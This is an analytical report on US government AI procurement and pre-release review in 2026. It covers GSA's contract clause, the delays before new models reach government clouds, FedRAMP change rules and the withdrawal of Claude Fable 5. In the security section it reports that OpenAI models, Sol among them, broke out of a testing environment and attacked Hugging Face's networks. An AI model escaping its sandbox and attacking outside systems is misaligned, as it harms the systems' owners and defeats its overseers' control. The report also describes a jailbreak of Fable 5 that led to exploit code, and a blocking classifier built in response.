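*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model more biased, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance. An upgrade with none of these effects would not require notice, so vendors can keep updating quickly. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time, so an agency could suddenly lose access to it.

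An earlier draft, from June, required vendors to give notice of model updates and to run the old and new models side by side for 30 days after a major change or 15 days after a minor one, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. This overlap would have given agencies time to compare the two models without delaying the new one. Will's account of the final clause includes the seven-day notice but no overlap.

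GSA took more than six months to settle the wording of its AI contract clause. It had published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), by March. Between March 20, the original deadline for comments, and October 19, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made ten main releases. GSA spent some of the time making substantive changes. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped a sweeping licence for the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft also gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could end a contract for cause.

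Vendors argued that the drafts would make it harder for agencies to get good models. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, said the clause would "limit federal access to cutting-edge AI". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that most sellers cannot meet some of the duties because they neither own nor run the underlying model. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* likewise said that under the March draft, small firms that build on a commercial platform might struggle to report its frequent updates.

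These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but their point about resellers is practical. A reseller can give seven days' notice only if the developer tells it about the change in time. The final clause still makes the main contractor responsible, although it requires only "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours and document its checks on subcontractors. Arranging this with a developer could delay a sale.

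PSC, a contractors' association, had asked for the clause to take effect in phases (PSC 2026). GSA narrowed the clause so that it no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally. It also set a cap of 25 percent of the order on a vendor's liability for the cost of shutting down a system after a termination for cause.

Critics outside the industry were more concerned about political pressure on vendors. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people could interpret very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text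 a significant improvement, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the text could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

The clause might also save time. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that their standard contract language for AI was outdated and that government-wide wording would help. All the agencies GAO selected wanted vetted terms they could reuse. A ready-made clause spares each buyer some drafting, but PALT would not include the time saved because that drafting happens before the solicitation.

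GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts on November 6, which would extend it to many of the quick orders agencies now favour. It is too early to see an effect on award times, because by December 5 the clause had been mandatory for 47 days. At the defense median of 97 days, most new stand-alone contracts solicited on October 19 would not yet have been awarded.

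## Dated cases: when new models reach government users

An agency that has bought a certified AI service still gets a new model only when the vendor adds it. Some models have known dates for both their public release and their arrival in a government service, and the lag is the time between the two.

### Three lags for one model

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after the administration asked it to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The model comes in a flagship version, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Federal customers got the GPT-5.6 family one day later, through the version of ChatGPT Enterprise that already had FedRAMP certification, according to an OpenAI spokesperson in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

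The one-day figure comes from the company and measures when the model became available to customers, rather than when their staff could use it. An unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got its GPT-5.6 models in late July, roughly two to three weeks after the public did.

Agencies that build their own tools on a government cloud waited longer. GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) for government and regulated industries, got Terra and Luna on August 24, after 46 days. That launch did not include Sol, as AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows. Azure Government, Microsoft's equivalent, got all three versions on September 9, after 62 days, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Microsoft (2026) had put GPT-5.6 on its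 commercial cloud on July 9, so the two-month delay affected only its government customers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days before GPT-5.6 reached Azure Government, so these customers were one release behind from their first day.

An agency can't always choose OpenAI's service, the quickest of the three, because it is certified only at the moderate level. The two government clouds also serve agencies that need the high level or defense levels 4 and 5.

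### Lags for ten models

The table below measures lag from the date the public could first use the model anywhere. "Approved" is the date AWS announced that a model already in GovCloud had met FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Levels 4 and 5.

| Model | Public release | Government service | Date there | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Azure Top Secret | May 2024 | About 14 months |
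| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Azure Government | Aug 12, 2024 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 20, 2024 | AWS GovCloud | Oct 31, 2024 | 133 |
| | | AWS Top Secret | Jan 13, 2025 | 207 |
| | | AWS GovCloud, approved | May 23, 2025 | 337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | AWS GovCloud | Nov 10, 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | Jan 15, 2026 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Jun 3, 2026 | 90 |
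| | | AWS GovCloud, approved | Jun 25, 2026 | 112 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | OpenAI's FedRAMP service | By Apr 27, 2026 | At most 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Jun 16–30, 2026 | 19–33 |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 9, 2026 | OpenAI's FedRAMP service | Jul 10, 2026 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | | AWS GovCloud | Aug 24, 2026 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6, all versions | | Azure Government | Sep 9, 2026 | 62 |
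| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | AWS GovCloud | Sep 1, 2026 | 0 |

Most of the Amazon dates come from the company's notices. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024) gives the date of the first Claude arrival, and AWS (2025) gives the date for Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.4, AWS (2026) gives the arrival date, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives the approval date. A newsletter from AWS (2026) puts Opus 4.8's arrival in the second half of June, and a notice from AWS (2026) covers Fable 5.1. The Top Secret date comes from AWS News Feed (2025), an aggregator. The 207-day figure assumes AWS installed the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet there, not its later revision. Microsoft (2024) announced GPT-4o for Azure Government, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government* gives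 that model's version date.

The wait for new models has become shorter. Of the three models released before 2025, the quickest took 91 days to reach any of these services. Of the seven released since September 2025, the median is Opus 4.8, which took 19 to 33 days. Part of the drop comes from OpenAI's own service, which got its moderate-level certification only in April 2026 and had two of the three shortest waits. On the Amazon and Microsoft clouds alone, the recent median is about 39 days, which is still less than half of 91.

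The 90-day figure for GPT-5.4 may overstate the wait for government users. The model was available on Microsoft's commercial cloud from March 5 (Moneypenny, 2026, *Introducing GPT-5.4 in Microsoft Foundry*), but Amazon may have needed some of the 90 days to start selling it to any customers. OpenAI's own certified service may also have had the model earlier.

The classified clouds show the largest change. GPT-4 took about 14 months to reach Microsoft's top secret cloud, going by the May 2024 date in Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). GPT-5.2 took 35 days, going by a Microsoft announcement (2026). These clouds are air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks), yet GPT-5.2 got there faster than GPT-5.6 got to the unclassified Azure Government. Microsoft says it sped up the GPT-5.2 release in response to requests from government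 customers, so a vendor's priorities may matter more than the technical obstacles.

When a model reaches a government cloud, it doesn't automatically become available in every tool there. Kiro, Amazon's programming assistant, gained GPT-5.4 in GovCloud in late June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had just reached the same cloud, but the only Claude model the AWS newsletter lists for Kiro is Sonnet 4.5, which was by then five main Anthropic releases behind.

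### Why a new model seldom needs a new approval

FedRAMP certifies a service, and the model is one component of it. GPT-5.6 reached agencies under the certification that ChatGPT Enterprise had held since April. GPT-5.5 was already in the service when OpenAI announced that certification, four days after the model's public release.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets the rules for changing a certified service in Classes B, C and D. The vendor classifies each change, first deciding whether it is significant. If it is, the vendor checks whether it would alter the service's certification class, then whether it is routine, then whether it is "transformative". Any other significant change is "adaptive".

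| Type of change | Example | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class change | Moving from Class C to Class D | Get a new assessment |
| Transformative | An AI feature that trains on federal data or sends it to a new outside service | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after verification |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
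| Routine recurring | Adding capacity, ordinary patches | Nothing |

Normally, only a class change requires approval. FedRAMP can require a vendor under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes. In an emergency, a vendor can make even a transformative change first and submit the paperwork later.

A new GPT in a service that already runs GPT models is thus normally an adaptive change. The rules impose no wait, and the agency may hear about the new model two weeks after its staff could start using it. A transformative change requires 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks, although a vendor could give notice before the public release. The vendor decides which label fits, and avoiding the notice period gives it a reason to prefer "adaptive". The vendor must keep records of each decision, but FedRAMP sees them only on request.

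Under the older process, which FedRAMP is phasing out, agency officials had to review and approve adaptive and transformative changes. BSA reported that such requests took 4 to 12 months, during which OpenAI would put out two to six main releases. FedRAMP published the first version of the new approach for 20x in June 2025. All certified vendors could choose to adopt it from July 2026, and existing ones must do so in 2027, with some grace periods. Some services may therefore still need approval for these changes under the older process.

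Amazon's record shows that a model may need its own approval even after the service offering it is authorized. Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, received FedRAMP High authorization on August 1, 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet became available on Bedrock in GovCloud that October. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced the model's own approval on May 23, 2025, 204 days after it reached GovCloud and 295 days after the service's authorization. Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 4, the day before.

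AWS generally treats new features of a certified service as covered unless it excludes them, and has them tested at the next assessment. But it keeps a separate list of certification status for Bedrock's models. This extra approval was much faster than before in the only recent case with both an arrival and an approval date, GPT-5.4, which took 22 days. AWS's notice for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention this approval, so an agency that needs the high level may have waited longer than the zero days in the table.

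Approval rules can't explain every delay either. Azure's OpenAI service had already held its high-level authorization for two years, but GPT-5.6 still took 62 days to arrive. Microsoft may have needed the time to install the models in separate data centres, find computing capacity there or run its own checks. Sanfilippo (2024), in *Azure Government*, warns customers that the arrival of services on that cloud is neither entirely predictable nor guaranteed. OpenAI's FedRAMP product is a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise that the company runs itself, so there is probably less to install.

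Whole products can also lag. Microsoft's Copilot assistant did not become available in GCC High until a year after FedRAMP authorized that suite, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft makes Copilot available to secure cloud customers* (2025).

### The Defense Department's 30-day goal

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy memo. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing models. If the department always met this deadline, its users would be about half a release behind OpenAI's public customers.

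The memo also lists authorizations to operate as one of the "blockers" to remove. It directs offices to accept each other's authorizations more quickly, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

The dated cases only partly test the goal. GPT-5.2 reached the classified clouds six days after the memo, too soon for the memo to have had much effect, and missed the goal by five days. Of the models that later reached clouds defense offices can use, Fable 5.1 met the goal and Opus 4.8 may have. GPT-5.6 reached Azure Government a month late, and GPT-5.4 took 112 days to get approval for levels 4 and 5.

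These dates don't show when defense staff could use a model. An office may still have to authorize and connect a model that reached GovCloud on time, and a model that arrived there late may have reached the department earlier by another route.

The best place to check whether the department is meeting its goal would be its own platform, GenAI.mil. According to a department release reposted by garymarklevin in *AI AND THE DOD*, over 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months, but a widely used platform can still have old models. A list of the models on GenAI.mil, with the date each one appeared, would settle the question.

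The deadline could also conflict with FedRAMP's rules. If a vendor has to treat a new model as a transformative change, it must give 30 business days of notice, which is longer than the 30 calendar days the deadline allows. The vendor would miss the deadline unless it gave notice before the public release.

### Does approving the service say anything about the model?

Critics can object that lags are short only because nobody checks the new model. FedRAMP's change rules sort models largely by what happens to federal data. Two models on the same servers with the same access to that data would get the same label, even if one were far better at breaking into computers.

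GPT-5.6 illustrates the objection. Nextgov/FCW reports that a group of OpenAI models, including Sol, carried out an automated attack on the networks of the AI model host Hugging Face after a breach from a testing environment. Agencies got Sol under a certification granted more than two months before its public release, so the assessment behind that certification can hardly have covered Sol's behavior. In July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said that developers with such an approach to information security did not belong in the federal marketplace. He was criticizing how companies protect their systems, which is the part of the problem FedRAMP is equipped to judge.

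The best reply is that a fresh security assessment for every model would not help. The assessor would look at the same servers, logs and access controls again, and agencies would wait months to learn nothing new about the model. Other checks are better suited to behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) describes a federal review that came before the public launch. GSA tests the models on its USAi platform. Developers also attach conditions of their own: Anthropic applies extra rules on data retention, safety review and access to Fable 5.1 wherever customers use it, GovCloud included. (Anthropic calls such models "Covered Models", which is a company category and not the one in the executive order.)

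This reply is convincing about FedRAMP but too optimistic about the other checks. The review before release is voluntary, and the executive order's threshold concerns hacking ability, so passing is weak evidence of whether a model will misread a benefits claim. GSA's contract clause requires notice of some harmful changes, but only in contracts that contain it. The agency's own testing best fits its work, but a one-day lag leaves no time for it. Returning to an older model may also be difficult, since an earlier version of OpenAI's help page said that older models were not available in its FedRAMP service for developers.

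A short pause for that testing would be reasonable. HHS staff got GPT-5.6 two to three weeks after the public, whatever the reason, a wait of about a third of OpenAI's average release interval. Hegseth's memo favors speed, stating that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that models don't reliably do what people intend. Accepting that risk is easier to defend for drafting letters than for battle management, which the memo also calls for AI to support.

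### Missing models and suppliers

The table of lags covers only seven of the 29 main releases since February 2025: four of OpenAI's ten, three of Anthropic's 13 and none of Google's six. Some of the other 22 may have reached government users promptly without a dated notice, and others may never have reached them. Vendors announce when a model arrives but have little reason to announce that one is late or isn't coming, so the typical lag is probably longer than the table suggests.

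Agencies have access to Gemini, even though Google is absent from these cases. Gemini for Government is certified, but the certification date doesn't show when each new model entered the service. Microsoft's model lists have a similar gap. One version marks GPT-5.1 as new in Azure Government but doesn't give the date it was added. Since November 10, 2026, FedRAMP's Marketplace has shown an availability date for each certified service within a vendor's offering. These dates would fill many of the gaps if vendors listed their models separately.

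Some models reach the government only in part. According to OpenAI's current help page, its FedRAMP service for developers has every flagship GPT model sold commercially, but not the specialized ones for life science, images or speech. In a browser, government users get only the basic chat mode, and their web search uses stored copies of pages. AWS (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, but with its full hacking and biology capabilities. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of customers, so an agency can have Fable 5.1 on the day of release and still lack the hacking or biology capabilities it wanted.

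Suppliers can also be missing for reasons unrelated to security or speed. Hegseth's memo gave the department 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Defense One (2026) explains that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general. A developer whose usage policy forbids some lawful military uses would have to change the policy or give up the contract.

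The department's release lists eight companies that will supply AI for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Anthropic is not among them, though the list alone doesn't show why. When a supplier is left out, its models have no arrival date, so the average lag omits them even if they might have passed a security review quickly.

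## Case reports: government review before public release

Federal customers got GPT-5.6 one day after the public did. But the public had already waited 13 days while OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the model to a small group of partners. A lag measured from public release leaves out those 13 days, because they delayed the public and federal customers alike.

Two government interventions in frontier releases have a detailed public record. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In both cases, officials had not yet finished the review framework that President Trump ordered on June 2 in Executive Order 14409, so reviews under that framework may go differently.

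### What the order sets up

In section 3 of the order, the White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to prepare a set of tests and a framework for using them.

The tests of hacking ability are classified. Read literally, the order lets the director of the NSA set the score at which a model counts as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The director presumably also decides whether a particular model reaches that score, since the order doesn't assign that job to anyone else.

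Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would count as covered. Officials who get access to a covered model must follow rules that protect the developer's trade secrets. Early access for trusted partners is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, and another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. If defenders can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it, delaying the public release has a benefit as well as a drawback.

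Section 3 has no procedure for handling a model that alarms the testers and gives officials no power to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. It also warns that some risks could go unexamined if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short.

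### Thirty days before what?

Accounts of the order differ on when the government would get its 30 days of access. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts this period before the planned public release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* puts it before "any wider release".

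Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service reads it the same way. Tom's Hardware is also right, because giving a model to partners is a wider release than giving it to the government alone. JURIST's version would be accurate only for a developer that skipped the partner stage.

The difference could add weeks to a schedule, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have access before the public. If the government took its full 30 days and partners then had 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that also expects a partner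 preview would need to allow more time.

An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives argued that this would slow their products. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* also reports a cut from 90 days to 30. Trump called off a signing planned for May, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, so the shorter window was probably one of few changes.

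A 90-day review would be longer than any of the 12 intervals between Anthropic's main releases since February 2025, and longer than seven of OpenAI's nine. A 30-day review would be longer than only two intervals at each company. If a review delayed every OpenAI release by 90 days, the public would be about 1.5 releases behind what the company had ready. With a 30-day delay, it would be half a release behind. Both figures assume that the review adds its full length to the schedule, which it may not.

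### Claude Fable 5: withdrawn after three days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

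At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026). Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

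The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

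If that is right, attackers could still get most of what Fable 5 offered them from other sources after its withdrawal. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong incentive to downplay the finding.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported method in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

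The change caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it performed worse. The false alarms could explain some of those complaints, since a blocked request goes to a weaker model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
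| June 12 | Commerce Department issues the directive; Anthropic withdraws both | 3 |
| June 26 | Government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| June 30 | Government lifts the export controls | 21 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | 22 |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) understates the length of the episode. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for 19, or a little longer if they used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nineteen days is just over a third of Anthropic's mean release interval. In the meantime, customers could use Opus 4.8, which was only 15 days old when Fable 5 became unavailable.

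The model was already on sale, so this was a recall and doesn't belong in an average of pre-release delays. Weeks of government testing before launch gave Anthropic no assurance that the model could stay on the market. The company argued that if the government treated every narrow bypass this way, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

### GPT-5.6: a 13-day preview

OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable 5 withdrawal, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. On June 24, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, wanted OpenAI to release the model first to a small group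 of government-approved partners because, the source said, it had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

The limited preview began on June 26. OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and got feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The Stack's *OpenAI releases 'our strongest model yet'* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced a public launch for July 9, as Axios' *Scoop* reported.

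Before the preview, OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete, working one without help. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would also help the company learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Axios did not report any results from CAISI's tests or any changes to the model because of them.

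The government may not have caused all 13 days of delay. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. The government's request caused almost no delay if OpenAI would have done that testing before a public launch anyway, but it caused the full 13 days if OpenAI would have launched on June 26 and kept testing afterwards. OpenAI's complaint that the process keeps the best tools from users suggests that the request caused some delay. The total delay could also exceed 13 days, because the earlier talks may have postponed the preview itself.

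GPT-5.6 came out 77 days after GPT-5.5. Without the 13-day preview, the gap would have been 64 days, still longer than OpenAI's median of 56, so the preview explains only part of the unusually long gap.

### Releases since July

GPT-6 Astra had a longer delay, but OpenAI says it imposed that delay itself. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. It paused internal work on Astra where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would test the model's capabilities with government agencies and AI safety organizations.

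By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks" while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. With these protections, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to get hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

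Astra came out on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, mentions internal and external testing but no government test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work by private testers, including the security firm Irregular and four companies that tried to break the safeguards. It is unclear whether the government tests planned in August took place before launch.

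The table covers the main releases since Trump signed the order. "Unknown" marks a missing date or confirmation and does not mean there was no review.

| Model | Public release | Government testing beforehand | Delay or interruption | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Yes, in the preceding weeks | Withdrawal after launch, under export controls | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | Yes, by CAISI | Limited preview at the government's request | 13 |
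| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Planned, but not confirmed | OpenAI's own delay | "Several weeks" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
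| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The government may well have tested some of the later Claude models. On June 30 Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards.

Main releases have been about as frequent since the order as before it. Across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the median interval between releases is 19 days, both for the nine releases since June 2 and for earlier ones. Anthropic's median fell from 70 days to 39. OpenAI's two intervals since the order, 77 and 56 days, are both longer than its earlier median of 49, but two intervals are too few to establish a slowdown.

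However, reviews can delay every release even when the intervals between releases look steady. Suppose a developer releases a model every 50 days and a new review then holds each one back by 13 days. The first interval grows to 63 days, but later intervals return to 50 because each model and its predecessor are both 13 days late. Users would get every model 13 days later than they would have without the review, but the release log would show only one long gap. To detect a constant delay, an outsider would need to know when each model was ready.

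### When a review adds no delay

Developers test their models before release whether or not the government is involved. Let d be the number of days that the developer's own testing takes, s the number of days into that testing when the government gets the model, and g the length of the government's tests. If the developer waits for both to finish:

added delay = max(0, s + g − d)

Suppose the developer tests for 40 days and the government needs 30. If officials get the model on day 5, they finish on day 35 and add no delay. A handover on day 20 adds 10 days, and a handover on day 40, when the developer has finished, adds the full 30.

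Fixing problems that the government finds can delay a release further. If officials report a flaw on day 35 and the developer needs 10 days to fix it, the release slips from day 40 to day 45. If they had reported it on day 20, the developer could have fixed it while other tests were still running.

Developers keep adjusting a model and its safeguards after an early handover, so a result from day 5 may not apply to the version they release on day 40, and officials may have to repeat some tests. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, which could make retesting easier. An early handover also helps only if CAISI or another agency has staff available to start testing.

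Government testers worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before launch, and it still came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, the shortest interval between Anthropic's main releases in nearly two years. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after announcing it on August 7. Any government tests that fit into that period would have added no delay, since OpenAI was holding the model back anyway.

A partner preview always precedes the public release, so it adds delay unless the developer would have released the model in stages anyway. OpenAI released Astra in stages, giving it to a limited set of organizations a few days before other paying customers.

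### Voluntary review or unofficial licensing

When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". On this view, OpenAI chose to agree to a request. OpenAI also describes its participation as voluntary.

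The official also said that the executive order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates what it does. The order only prevents section 3 from being read as authority for a licence, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The request to OpenAI became public 13 days later, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

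Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. According to Roytburg and Nolan, critics fear that officials could favour some companies over others, and that those disfavoured would have no legal recourse.

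The GPT-5.6 preview was legally voluntary, and no evidence has emerged that officials threatened OpenAI. But a request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best model. The White House's position would be more convincing if a developer had declined such a request, released its model on schedule and suffered no consequences.

The process was not quite licensing, because a normal licensing system has published criteria, a dated decision and usually a right of appeal. A company in OpenAI's position faced the delay without those protections.

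OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It argued that the process keeps new tools from cyber defenders as well as other users. Whether the delay helps defenders depends partly on who gets early access. Twenty well-chosen partners could fix flaws in software that millions of people use, but a small utility company outside that group gets no head start.

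The two companies want different permanent rules. The day after the order, according to longform.social, OpenAI proposed that CAISI assess the most capable models before release but have no power to approve or block them. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress has written into law and that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A review under OpenAI's plan could delay a release only for as long as the developer was willing to wait, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block a model indefinitely, provided it followed known rules.

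### What the unpublished framework leaves out of the record

The White House finished the framework on time in August, but CBS News found it still unpublished in September. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* points out that the order classifies the tests but not the framework. A White House official replied that the administration would not share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

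Accounts differ on how much the developers knew. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on August 4, the day of a White House briefing. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement.

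Developers who do not know the details of the White House's AI evaluation framework are at a disadvantage. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A small company can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan a launch around the review without knowing the rules.

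The first problem in measuring delays is that outsiders do not know which models are covered. Of the nine releases in the table, all nine or only two could be covered models, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the government reviewed or how long the average review took. A model's capability is only a rough guide to whether it is covered, because the threshold is secret and concerns only hacking.

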